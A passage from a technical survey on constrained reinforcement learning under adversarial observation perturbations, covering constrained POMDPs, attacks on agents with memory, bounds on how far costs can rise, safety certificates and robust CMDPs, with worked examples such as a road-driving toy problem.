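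Kim and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent receives no information. It can be pictured as a machine that works at first and breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step, without any visible sign. The agent can use the machine once, at a cost of 1, and receives a reward of 1 if it still works. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 0.95, a deterministic agent cannot use the machine immediately. It has to wait one step, which lowers the discounted cost to 0.9 and the expected reward to $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. An agent that uses the machine immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise never, gets an expected reward of 0.95.

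Their own method records how much of the budget remains alongside the belief. If $d_t$ is the cost the agent may still incur from step $t$ on, then

$$d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of the current action. For example, an agent that has a budget of 1 and spends 0.19 has $0.81/0.9=0.9$ left, measured from the next step. A small linear program then mixes at most two plans to use up what remains. The method subtracts expected costs because policies in constrained POMDPs do not normally react to the costs that actually occur.

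If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, the occupancy linear program for CMDPs still applies, with beliefs in place of states. Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to larger problems by choosing a finite set of beliefs and replacing any other belief with a weighted average of those in the set. This gives the agent extra information, as if it sometimes learned which of the averaged beliefs was correct, so the program's optimal reward is an upper bound on the true optimum. The program's estimate of the cost has no such guarantee. Poupart and colleagues prove that the resulting policy may exceed its budget, so one has to compute its exact cost afterwards and, if that is too high, solve again with a lower budget.

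*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) describes how online planners search only the histories that the agent could reach from its present situation, instead of covering the whole space of beliefs, and adjust a Lagrange multiplier during the search.

A more recent approach gives up the full history. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* treats the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations as the state of an ordinary CMDP. It assumes that old information fades, in the sense that the total variation distance between any two beliefs shrinks by at least a factor $\beta<1$ whenever both are updated with the same action and observation. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, using the shorter history then changes the discounted reward and cost of a policy by at most

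$$\delta(l)=\frac{2\beta^{\,l}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the designer lowers the budget by $\delta(l)$, any policy feasible in the simplified model is also feasible in the original. For $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a window of $l=8$ gives $\delta=0.78$, which would reduce a budget of 1 to 0.22. With $l=12$, $\delta$ falls to 0.05, but there are more than 33 million possible windows even with two labels and two actions.

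### Why an unknown adversary is not a POMDP

The belief update needs the probabilities $\nu(o|s')$, which an agent does not have if it does not know its adversary. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, identify this as the key difference from a POMDP, where observations come from a fixed function. The SA-CMDP has a set of possible observation distributions, and the constraint must hold for each of them.

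Assigning a prior probability to each adversary and including the adversary's identity in the hidden state produces a constrained POMDP, but its constraint limits only the cost averaged over the prior. A policy can satisfy this constraint and still far exceed the budget under an adversary with low prior probability.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) considers a finite list of candidate POMDPs without a prior over them, and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. This problem is equivalent to a single POMDP with a set of possible initial beliefs. The paper also proves that any such problem can be converted into one where the candidates differ only in their observations and rewards. An agent that knows it faces one of several deterministic adversaries has the same problem, but with a cost budget.

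Robust POMDPs allow infinitely many candidate models. In *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, Osogami (2015) lets the transition and observation probabilities take any values in a given region and maximises the worst-case reward. He proves that the maximum is a convex function of the belief and that value iteration converges to it. In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020) compute policies with a fixed amount of memory that meet a specification under every permitted distribution, which they describe as intractable in general. An SA-CMDP whose agent has memory is a robust POMDP with a cost budget, in which the transitions are known and the observation distribution in state $s$ can be any distribution over $B(s)$.

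A complete definition must specify whether the adversary chooses its probabilities once, at the start, or again at every step. Marnix Suilen points out in seminar slides on robust POMDPs that this distinction makes no difference in robust MDPs, where memoryless deterministic policies are sufficient. It can matter a great deal when the agent has memory, because the agent can learn the adversary's probabilities if they never change.

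An adversary that chooses at every step is a player in a game. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) interprets robust POMDPs as such games, and McMahan and colleagues do the same for attacks on reinforcement learning. They note that the agent's optimal defence generally depends on its history, so the attacker's best response must also depend on history. If the attacker only wants to minimise the agent's reward, the game is zero-sum, so any Nash equilibrium gives the agent an optimal defence.

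A cost budget disrupts this structure because, under the most cautious reading of the SA-CMDP, one adversary minimizes the reward and a separate one maximizes the cost. A single adversary with a weighted objective cannot replace both.

### The road example with memory

An original variant of the road example shows how learning from observations can go wrong. Each road is now blocked with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and the adversary may show either label on any road. The budget is a long-run average cost of 0.1 per step, so mistakes during a finite learning period do not affect the average. The agent sees labels but not its rewards or costs.

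The four deterministic adversaries produce the label "blocked" with different frequencies: 0.3 if the labels are true, 0.7 if the adversary swaps them, 0 if it always shows "clear" and 1 if it always shows "blocked". (With roads blocked half the time, as in the original example, true and swapped labels would have the same frequency.) An agent that counts labels can therefore work out which of the four it faces and adopt the best response.

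If the labels are true, the best response is to drive fast on every "clear" label and on a third of the "blocked" labels. The expected cost is $0.3\times\tfrac13=0.1$ and the expected reward is $0.7+0.1=0.8$. If the labels are swapped, the agent does the reverse, with the same cost and reward. If the labels never change, they carry no information, and the agent drives fast a third of the time. The agent therefore meets the budget against all four adversaries.

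Now suppose the adversary ignores the road and shows "blocked" at random with probability 0.3. These labels have the same distribution as true ones, so the agent cannot tell them apart by counting. It concludes that the labels are true and drives fast 80% of the time, whether the road is blocked or clear. Its cost is $0.3\times0.8=0.24$.

An adversary can do even more damage without changing how often each label appears. It can show "clear" on every blocked road and "blocked" on 3/7 of the clear ones, so "blocked" again appears with probability $0.7\times\tfrac37=0.3$. The agent then drives fast on every blocked road.

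| Adversary | Frequency of "blocked" | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Always "clear" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Always "blocked" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Always swapped | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "Blocked" at random | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| "Clear" on blocked roads, "blocked" on 3/7 of clear ones | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A memoryless agent could not pass the first four tests and fail the last two, because against a memoryless policy some deterministic adversary is always at least as harmful as any randomised one. For example, suppose a memoryless agent always drives fast on "clear" and does so a third of the time on "blocked". Its cost under random labels is also 0.24, but this is a weighted average of 0.3, its cost if the adversary always shows "clear", and 0.1, its cost if the adversary always shows "blocked". Testing it against the constant "clear" label would therefore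 reveal the danger. The agent with memory detects each constant label and becomes cautious, but it does not detect an adversary that switches between them at random.

The attack can also be deterministic. Suppose the agent counts only the first 1,000 labels and then settles on a response. The adversary can show true labels for those 1,000 steps and "clear" from then on, which also gives a long-run cost of 0.3.

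In this example, an agent cannot keep any of the advantage by using past labels. For any policy, let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the long-run probabilities with which the agent drives fast on "clear" and on "blocked" when the labels are true. Its cost is then $0.3\bar y$. The adversary in the last row of the table produces an identical stream of labels, so the agent behaves in the same way, but its cost is $0.3\bar x$. To meet the budget in both cases, it must keep $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ at or below 1/3, so it earns at most 1/3 when the labels are true. An agent that ignores the labels and drives fast a third of the time also earns 1/3.

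The result depends on the agent not seeing its costs. If it saw them, it could drive slowly whenever its average cost so far exceeded 0.1, and would meet the long-run budget against every adversary. Kim and colleagues mention policies that react to actual costs as a possible extension of the constrained POMDP. This extension is valuable for safety when the agent has a reliable signal of harm, such as a collision sensor that the adversary cannot corrupt.

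### The worst adversary against an agent with memory

The method for finding the worst adversary of a memoryless policy still works if the adversary's state includes the agent's memory. Let $m$ be the contents of that memory before the current observation, so that the adversary's MDP has states $(s,m)$. When the adversary shows $\tilde s$, the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|m,\tilde s)$ and updates its memory, and the environment transitions as before. If the memory is finite, there is a worst adversary that is deterministic and depends only on $(s,m)$. The attack that waits for 1,000 steps has this form, since it depends on the agent's counter and changes when the counting stops.

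McMahan and colleagues describe the same extension and show that an optimal attack can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the environment and of the policy, where the policy is written as a table from histories to action probabilities. If an agent remembers its last 20 labels on the road, this table has over a million rows. A recurrent neural network's memory is a vector of real numbers, so no complete table exists and one can only search for harmful attacks.

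A safety test for an agent with memory therefore has to include attacks that can depend on its memory. The critic-based attacks of Liu and colleagues choose an observation from the current state alone, so using them unchanged would repeat the mistake of testing the road agent against only four adversaries.

### How hard the defender's problem is

*Solving Truly Massive Budgeted Monotonic POMDPs with Oracle-Guided Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that finding an optimal policy for a finite-horizon POMDP is generally PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers believe its hardest problems are harder than the NP-complete ones. An ordinary POMDP is the special case of the defender's problem with one known adversary and a budget that never binds, so the defender's general problem is at least as hard.

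The problem remains hard when the agent is restricted to memoryless policies, since the NP-hardness result of McMahan and colleagues covers them too. A short construction shows why. It uses a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true", each with three different variables. An episode picks a clause at random and asks the agent for the values of its three variables, one at a time. The observation shows only the variable's name, and the perturbation sets allow no other observation. At the end, the agent earns 1 if at least one of its answers makes the clause true.

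A deterministic memoryless agent gives the same answer every time it sees the same variable. Its policy is an assignment of true or false to each variable, and it earns 1 in every episode only if that assignment satisfies every clause. If no such assignment exists, a randomised policy cannot earn a perfect score either. Finding the best policy would therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable, an NP-complete problem. An agent that could see the true state would know the clause and could give an answer that makes it true.

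### Defences that use history

Sun and Zheng avoid the missing probabilities by keeping a set of possible states in place of a belief. The set $M_0$ contains every state that the adversary could have disguised as the first observation. After each action, the agent works out which states it could have reached from the current set, and keeps those that are also consistent with the new observation $o_{t+1}$:

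$$M_{t+1}=\{s':\ p(s'|s,a_t)>0 \text{ for some } s\in M_t\}\ \cap\ \{s':\ o_{t+1}\in B(s')\}.$$

For example, suppose a car is somewhere between 8 and 10 metres along a track and moves forward exactly 1 metre, so it is now between 9 and 11. A sensor with an error of up to 2 metres then reads 12. The reading alone would allow any position from 10 to 14, but together with the earlier range it puts the car between 10 and 11.

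This update never excludes the true state, whatever the adversary does, because it makes no assumption about which permitted observation the adversary will choose. This also limits how many states it can rule out. In the road example, either label can appear on either kind of road and conditions are independent, so the set always contains both possibilities. The method helps when movement is predictable and the sensor's errors are bounded.

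Sun and Zheng's agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case estimated reward over the set $M_t$. In a simulated grid with continuous positions, under a gradient-based attack with $\varepsilon=0.5$, it earned 176 on average. It earned 46 when it used the estimated state without the pessimistic choice, and −71 when it was pessimistic over the whole ball around the observation. These averages come from only 10 episodes and vary widely, with a standard deviation of 134 for the second version, but the difference between 176 and −71 is still large.

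Because intersecting sets in many dimensions is too slow, the implemented agent approximates the set with a recurrent network that produces several guesses about the true state. Sun and Zheng train this network on data from a random agent and a random attacker. The guesses may exclude the true state, especially if the real attacker behaves unlike the one in training. Sun and Zheng leave attackers that could exploit or manipulate the agent's belief as an open problem, so their experiments do not show how well the method would work against an adversary like those in the road example. The method also considers only reward, with no cost budget.

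A recurrent policy can use history without estimating the state explicitly. The 2021 follow-up to the SA-MDP paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trains an LSTM policy, which carries a learned summary of its past inputs from step to step. The method alternates between training the agent and training an attacker. Sun and Zheng object that this takes a lot of computation in large environments and that the network does not explicitly estimate the true state. The worst-case adversary would also react to the LSTM's summary, so an attacker that sees only the environment's state may miss the policy's weaknesses.

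An agent can sometimes reduce its uncertainty without memory. Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, do this by using redundancy within a single reading. In their example, a moving cart has to balance a pendulum, and the sensors report both the sine and the cosine of the pendulum's angle. Their squares must add up to 1, so a reading that breaks this rule is false. Gupta and Yang train a network to estimate the true state from the altered reading while an adversary learns to alter it. They show that networks can come close to an equilibrium of this game if one exists, but they assume that one does and warn that training may not converge.

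Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy should in general depend on all past observations, but they certify the safety only of policies that use the latest one. They say that an extension to finite histories would be straightforward, but it does make the certificate harder to obtain. If a policy uses its last ten observations, the adversary may have altered all ten, and the certificate has to cover every combination of those changes.

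## Bounds on how far the cost can rise

Dynamic programming gives the exact worst-case cost of a memoryless policy, but it needs a table with an entry for every state. When there are too many states for that, a designer can still bound the rise in cost from a few numbers. The most important is the largest change in behaviour that a permitted false observation can cause:

$$\delta=\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

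If $\delta=0$, no attack has any effect. In the road example, the optimal policy without an attack drives fast with probability 1 on "clear" and 0.2 on "blocked", so $\delta=0.8$.

Liu and colleagues instead use the smoothness of the policy. A policy is $L$-Lipschitz if the total variation distance between its action distributions in two states is at most $L$ times the distance between the states. If $B(s)$ is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, then $\delta\le L\varepsilon$. For example, if $L$ is 0.1 per metre, a sensor error of half a metre in position changes the action distribution by at most 0.05.

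### One false observation

Suppose the adversary alters the observation in state $s$ and then stops. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, the cost of a step lies between 0 and $C_m$ and may depend on the next state, so $c(s,a)$ is an average over next states. A state is unsafe if entering it can incur a cost, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state directly from $s$. Their one-step bound is that the expected discounted cost from $s$ rises by at most

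$$2L\varepsilon\Big(p_sC_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

To derive it, note that the environment still moves on from $s$, so the attack only changes the probabilities of the actions. The rise is therefore

$$\sum_a\big[\pi(a|\nu(s))-\pi(a|s)\big]\,Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The absolute differences in probability add up to twice the total variation distance, so their sum is at most $2L\varepsilon$. Each $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is at most the bracketed term in the bound, because the expected cost of the first step is at most $p_sC_m$ and the cost of each later step is at most $C_m$.

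The factor of 2 is unnecessary. A false observation takes probability from some actions and gives the same amount to others, and that amount is the total variation distance. The cost therefore rises by at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$. Suppose a shifted reading lowers a car's probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.6, and the future cost is 1 after braking and 5 after accelerating. The cost rises by $0.3\times(5-1)=1.2$. Multiplying the sum of the absolute differences in probability by the highest cost gives a looser bound of $0.6\times5=3$.

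Liu and colleagues interpret $p_s$ as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. That may be good advice, but the bound provides little support for it. With $\gamma=0.99$, reducing $p_s$ from 1 to 0 lowers the bracket from $100C_m$ to $99C_m$, because the bound assumes the highest possible cost at every later step.

### A whole episode under attack

If the adversary may alter every observation, Liu and colleagues' episodic bound for a policy that is feasible without an attack is

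$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)\le\kappa+2L\varepsilon C_m\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The proof uses a result from Achiam and co-authors' 2017 work on constrained policy optimisation. The result compares two policies by averaging over the states that the first one visits. The second policy visits different states, so the result includes a correction for the difference, which becomes the term with the 4.

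The 4 in the proof's term $4\gamma L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ could be a 2. The line before it has the correction $2\gamma D_{\mathrm{TV}}/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is at most $L\varepsilon$, so the correction is at most $2\gamma L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

In fact, the correction is not needed at all. The performance difference lemma, a standard result, compares the two policies using the states that the attacked agent visits:

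$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)-V_c^{\pi}(\mu_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\rho^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\sum_a\big[\pi(a|\nu(s))-\pi(a|s)\big]Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Here $\rho^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the attacked agent spends in state $s$. To see why the equation holds, let $J_n$ be the cost if the adversary attacks the first $n$ steps and then stops. $J_0$ is the ordinary cost, and $J_n$ approaches the attacked cost as $n$ grows. $J_{n+1}$ and $J_n$ differ only in whether the adversary attacks the action taken after $n$ steps, so their difference is $\gamma^n$ times the average of the inner sum over the states the attacked agent reaches at that point. Summing these differences over $n$ gives the equation.

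The inner sum is at most $\delta$ times the gap between the highest and lowest $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$, and that gap is at most $C_m/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)-V_c^{\pi}(\mu_0)\le\frac{\delta\,C_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This simplification of the episodic bound is an original calculation. It works because Liu and colleagues replace their average over states with a maximum, so it doesn't matter which policy's states they average over.

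### The earlier bound on lost reward

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a similar bound for the SA-MDP. They limit the loss of reward, in the worst starting state, to $\alpha\delta$, with

$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|,$$

where $\max|R|$ is the largest absolute reward in one step.

The constant in the theorem's bound is slightly too small when rewards can be negative. Suppose a robot earns 1 at each step for staying at its post. If it leaves, it earns −1 then and at every later step. It always stays when its observation is true, and leaves with probability 0.1 when shown one particular false observation. With $\gamma=0.5$, its value is 2 without an attack. If the adversary shows the false observation at every step, the value $V$ satisfies $V=0.9(1+0.5V)+0.1(-2)$, so $V\approx1.27$. The loss is about 0.73, which exceeds the theorem's bound of $6\times0.1=0.6$.

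The error seems to come from the first step of the proof, where one term is missing a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that appears in the related result quoted by Liu and colleagues. Restoring the factor gives $\alpha=2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which allows a loss of 0.8 in this example. The printed theorem still holds for costs, which are never negative, because the printed $\alpha$ is at least 1.5 times the constant $C_m/(1-\gamma)^2$ from the performance difference lemma.

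### Is the episodic bound tight?

A bound is normally called tight if, for given values of its parameters, some problem reaches it. The episodic bound is not tight in this sense when $L\varepsilon$ is positive, because the performance difference lemma gives a bound less than half as large. Liu and colleagues call their bounds tight because the permitted rise shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ or $L$ approaches zero, but this would also be true of bounds a thousand times larger.

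The performance difference bound is not tight either, since it counts the same probability more than once. One can avoid this by imagining an attacked and an unattacked agent that start in the same state and share their random draws. This technique is called coupling. While the two agents are in the same state, one can pair their draws so that they choose different actions with probability at most $\delta$. If they choose the same action, they incur the same cost and move to the same next state. They have therefore agreed on all of the first $t+1$ actions with probability at least $(1-\delta)^{t+1}$. Once they separate, their costs differ by at most $C_m$ per step. The rise is therefore at most

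$$C_m\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^{t+1}\big]=\frac{\delta\,C_m}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

Replacing the probability $1-(1-\delta)^{t+1}$ with its upper estimate $(t+1)\delta$ gives exactly the performance difference bound. After enough steps, $(t+1)\delta$ exceeds 1, the maximum possible probability.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the same flaw in a different setting. The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's estimated value when the agent's model of the environment is slightly wrong. They showed that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fixed amount of probability at every step, until the total is more than all the probability there is. Their corrected bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is

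$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

where $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the expected reward and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest summed absolute error in the transition probabilities. An observation attack changes the expected cost of a step by at most $\delta C_m$ and the summed transition probabilities by at most $2\delta$. Setting $\epsilon_R=\delta$ and $\epsilon_T=2\delta$, and multiplying by $C_m$, gives the coupling bound. The substitution is original, but the underlying theorem is theirs.

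The coupling bound is tight, as the following example shows. A robot works beside a water pipe. It never touches the pipe when its observations are true, but breaks it with probability $\delta$ per step when they are false. Once the pipe breaks, the robot incurs a cost of $C_m$ at that step and, because of the leak, at every later step. Without an attack the cost is zero. Under attack the cost satisfies $V=(1-\delta)\gamma V+\delta C_m/(1-\gamma)$, and solving for $V$ gives exactly the coupling bound. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight with a similar example, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave.

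The table compares the bounds on the rise in cost for $\gamma=0.99$, $C_m=1$ and $\max_s p_s=1$, with $L\varepsilon=\delta$. No policy can cost more than 100 in this setting, so a bound of 100 or more is useless.

| $\delta$ | Episodic bound | Episodic bound with 2 instead of 4 | SA-MDP bound | Performance difference | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
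| 0.001 | 27.9 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 992 | 596 | 198 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 81,200 | 41,600 | 1,980 | 1,000 | 91.7 |

The episodic bound becomes useless at $\delta\approx0.0025$ and the performance difference bound at $\delta=0.01$. The coupling bound reaches 100 only at $\delta=1$.

### When the damage is not permanent

Even a tight bound can greatly overestimate the rise in a particular problem, because it must also hold for problems such as the leaking pipe. For the unattacked optimum on the road, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.8$, the episodic bound limits the rise to 4,768, the performance difference bound to 80 and the coupling bound to 9.8. The true rise is 4, from 1 to 5. No policy on the road can cost more than 10, so the rise cannot exceed 9, and none of the three bounds improves on that limit.

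The performance difference lemma gives a much tighter bound before the final simplification. On a clear road, both actions have the same future cost, so a false label doesn't raise the cost. On a blocked road, driving fast adds 1 more to the cost than driving slowly, and neither action affects later roads. Half of the roads are blocked, so the rise is at most $10\times0.5\times0.8\times1=4$, which equals the actual rise. If the sensor can only give false alarms, the same calculation gives a rise of zero, because the adversary can mislead the agent only on clear roads.

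Problems from which the agent can recover fall between the road and the pipe. Suppose an action affects expected costs for at most $k$ steps, including the current one. The gap between the highest and lowest $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is then at most $C_m(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, and the rise is at most

$$\frac{\delta\,C_m(1-\gamma^k)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $k=10$, this bound is 9.6, compared with 50.3 from the coupling bound. A designer may therefore gain more by showing that the agent recovers quickly from mistakes than by making the policy a little smoother.

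### What the bounds require of a trained policy

Robot policies usually choose continuous actions such as motor forces. A deterministic policy of this kind has $\delta=1$ if a false observation changes its action even slightly. Adding noise to the actions lowers $\delta$. Zhang and colleagues consider a policy that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each component of the action. They give the total variation distance as approximately $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,d/\sigma$, where $d$ is the distance between the intended actions under the true and false observations. They leave out the factor of one half in the usual definition, so the value to use in the bounds above is half of that, about $0.4\,d/\sigma$.

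If a false reading shifts the intended action by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, $\delta$ is about 0.08. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $C_m=1$, the coupling bound is then about 90 out of a possible 100. More noise would lower $\delta$ but make the robot less precise, and could raise its cost when there is no attack.

For an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, the coupling argument bounds the rise in cost by $C_m\sum_{t=1}^{T}[1-(1-\delta)^t]$. In the 2022 Car-Run task, an episode lasted 200 steps and the cost limit was 5. Even if a policy had zero cost when not attacked, this bound would guarantee that limit only for $\delta$ below about 0.00025. With the perturbation radius of 0.05 used there, $L$ would have to be below about 0.005, so the policy would nearly ignore its observations.

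The same bound also gives a lower bound on $\delta$ when the rise in cost is known. The attacks raised the average cost of the undefended Car-Run policy from 0.16 to 184. A rise this large is possible only if $\delta$ is at least about 0.06, so some permitted false observation changes the policy's action distribution by at least that much.

Finding a safe value of $\delta$ for a neural network is difficult. A gradient search can miss the most disruptive observation and so underestimate $\delta$, which would invalidate the guarantee. Convex relaxation gives a safe upper estimate. Zhang and colleagues report that the fastest version takes only a few times as much computation as running the network but gives very loose estimates, while the more precise versions can be orders of magnitude slower. Each calculation also covers only one true state, whereas the bounds require $\delta$ for every state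 the attacked agent might reach.

All these bounds hold for adversaries that remember the past or change their method, provided the policy is memoryless and the adversary cannot see the agent's random draws. An adversary that sees the draws can raise the cost even when $\delta=0$, as it did against the road policy $x=y=0.2$. If the agent has memory, a false observation can leave its current action unchanged but alter what it remembers. The attacked and unattacked agents may then behave differently later, even in the same state. To cover this case, $\delta$ would have to measure the difference between action distributions after entire histories of true and false observations.

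### Lowering the budget in advance

A designer can use a bound to train a policy without simulating any attack. Let $\beta(\delta)$ be the coupling bound. If a policy's ordinary cost satisfies

$$V_c^{\pi}(\mu_0)\le\kappa-\beta(\delta)$$

and no permitted observation changes its action distribution by more than $\delta$, then the policy is robustly feasible. The designer reserves part of the budget for attacks and trains the policy to stay within the remainder.

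The choice of bound can determine whether this method works. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, $C_m=1$ and the budget is 10, or 0.1 per step. For a policy with $\delta=0.001$, the coupling bound leaves a budget of 0.9. The performance difference bound leaves a budget of 0, so only a policy with zero cost would qualify, and the episodic bound exceeds the whole budget. Even with the coupling bound, the method stops working at $\delta\approx0.0011$.

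In an ordinary CMDP, the best reward is a concave function of the budget. If its slope at the current budget is $\lambda$, lowering the budget by $\beta$ lowers the best reward by at least $\lambda\beta$, and by more if the slope gets steeper as the budget shrinks. On the road with true labels, the slope is 1, so reducing the budget from 0.1 to 0.05 per step lowers the best reward from 0.6 to 0.55.

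Lowering the budget is not enough to make a policy safe under attack if the policy still reacts strongly to its observations. Suppose the designer reduces the road budget to zero. The best policy then drives fast on every "clear" label and slowly on every "blocked" one. It earns less reward when the labels are true, but its worst-case cost under attack is still 0.5 per step.

So the designer also has to limit $\delta$. On the road, the rise per step is at most $\delta/2$. If the adversary can show either label and $\delta\le0.2$, the best policy that satisfies both limits has $x=0.2$ and $y=0.2-\delta$, and it earns $0.2-\delta/2$ with true labels. This reward is highest at $\delta=0$, which gives the robust optimum $x=y=0.2$ and a reward of 0.2. In other problems, reacting to observations may raise the reward enough to justify using some of the cost budget, and the designer would have to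 try several values of $\delta$. The designer can keep $\delta$ small by adding a training penalty for changes in the action distribution.

### Certificates for a particular policy

The bounds above use a single number for the whole policy, so they assume that any change of action could be disastrous. A certificate instead depends on what a particular policy would do when attacked. For example, Wu and colleagues give a certified radius within which no attack can drive the agent into an unsafe state over a fixed horizon.

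Their policies have two parts. The first estimates the state, such as the positions of nearby cars, from a camera image, and the second chooses an action from that estimate. The adversary perturbs the image. The designers know the true states during training, so they can train the first part with ordinary supervised learning.

For a given image and radius $\varepsilon$, the method first bounds how far the adversary can shift the estimated state. It then bounds the value that the second part assigns to each action over that range of estimates, and keeps every action that could have the highest value. The resulting set includes every action the adversary could make the policy take at that moment.

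The algorithm, TASC, builds a tree of possible futures from these sets. It starts with the path the vehicle follows without an attack and tries a series of increasing radii. When a larger radius adds an action to the set at some point on the path, TASC simulates that action and everything the adversary could cause afterwards. If any branch reaches an unsafe state, TASC stops and returns the last radius at which no branch did. A designer can interrupt the algorithm at any time and use the radius certified so far.

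If the action sets include every action that the adversary can cause, the certified radius is never too large. If they also exclude every action that the adversary cannot cause, the certified radius falls short of the true limit by at most the largest gap between successive trial radii. In practice, the action sets estimated for neural networks usually include some actions that the adversary cannot cause. A branch that reaches a crash may then be one that no attack could produce, in which case the certified radius will be smaller than necessary.

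The tree could become very large, since two possible actions at each of 15 steps already give 32,768 paths. Wu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated driving tasks, where a state was unsafe if the vehicle collided with another or came within one unit of distance of it. TASC explored at most 5% of the tree, and less than 0.001% for a horizon of 15 steps, because most small perturbations did not change the chosen action. Policies trained without a defence or with basic adversarial training did not receive meaningful certificates. Policies trained with bounds on the network's outputs did better, although the results varied between tasks.

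The method needs a deterministic simulator, and it certifies a policy for one starting state. If outcomes were random, the tree would have to include every possible outcome of every action.

### Expected cost and unsafe states

The robust optimal policy in the road example stays within its budget, but it has a 79% chance of driving fast on a blocked road at least once in 15 steps. If that counted as unsafe, the policy could not receive a certificate for any radius, even zero.

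Suppose each step in an unsafe state costs 1. If the agent enters one within the first 15 steps, its discounted cost is at least $\gamma^{14}$, or 0.87 with $\gamma=0.99$. A worst-case cost of at most 0.5 therefore only guarantees that the agent has less than a 58% chance of entering an unsafe state in those steps. To guarantee a chance below 1%, the designer would need to keep the worst-case cost below 0.0087.

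A certificate for 15 steps rules out unsafe states during those steps but does not limit what happens afterwards. With $\gamma=0.99$, the later steps carry 86% of the total discounted weight, so the worst-case cost could still reach 86 out of a possible 100. A certificate would have to cover 230 steps to guarantee a cost below 10.

One could adapt Wu and colleagues' tree to a cost budget by adding up the costs along each branch instead of looking only for unsafe states. In their deterministic setting, the highest total on any branch, plus $\gamma^TC_m/(1-\gamma)$ for the costs after its $T$ steps, is an upper bound on the worst-case cost from that starting state. Wu and colleagues also mention other researchers' certificates, which guarantee a minimum total reward under attack. In principle, such a certificate would apply to an SA-CMDP if the designer used the negative of the cost as the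 reward, since a lower bound on that reward gives an upper bound on the cost.

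## Comparison with constrained processes whose dynamics are uncertain

A robust CMDP models changes in dynamics, such as a slippery road that makes a car drift towards the wall. An attack that makes the car misread its position causes a similar drift. Solvers and theorems for robust CMDPs can evaluate a fixed policy under such an attack, but most of them fail when the agent has to choose the policy.

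### The robust CMDP and its uncertainty set

In a robust CMDP, the agent sees the true state, but it knows only that the transition law $p$ lies in an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$. With $V_f^{\pi,p}$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under law $p$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\min_{p\in\mathcal P}V_r^{\pi,p}(\mu_0)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad\max_{p'\in\mathcal P}V_c^{\pi,p'}(\mu_0)\le\kappa .$$

A designer usually builds $\mathcal P$ around an estimated law. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, takes the estimate from data. If the agent has tried an action $n$ times in a state, the set contains every distribution whose summed absolute difference from the estimate is at most

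$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^{|S|}|S||A|}{\eta}},$$

which ensures that $\mathcal P$ contains the true law with probability at least $1-\eta$. With two states, two actions, $\eta=0.05$ and 100 trials of each action, this radius is 0.34, so the estimate may misplace up to 0.17 of the probability. After 10,000 trials the radius is 0.034.

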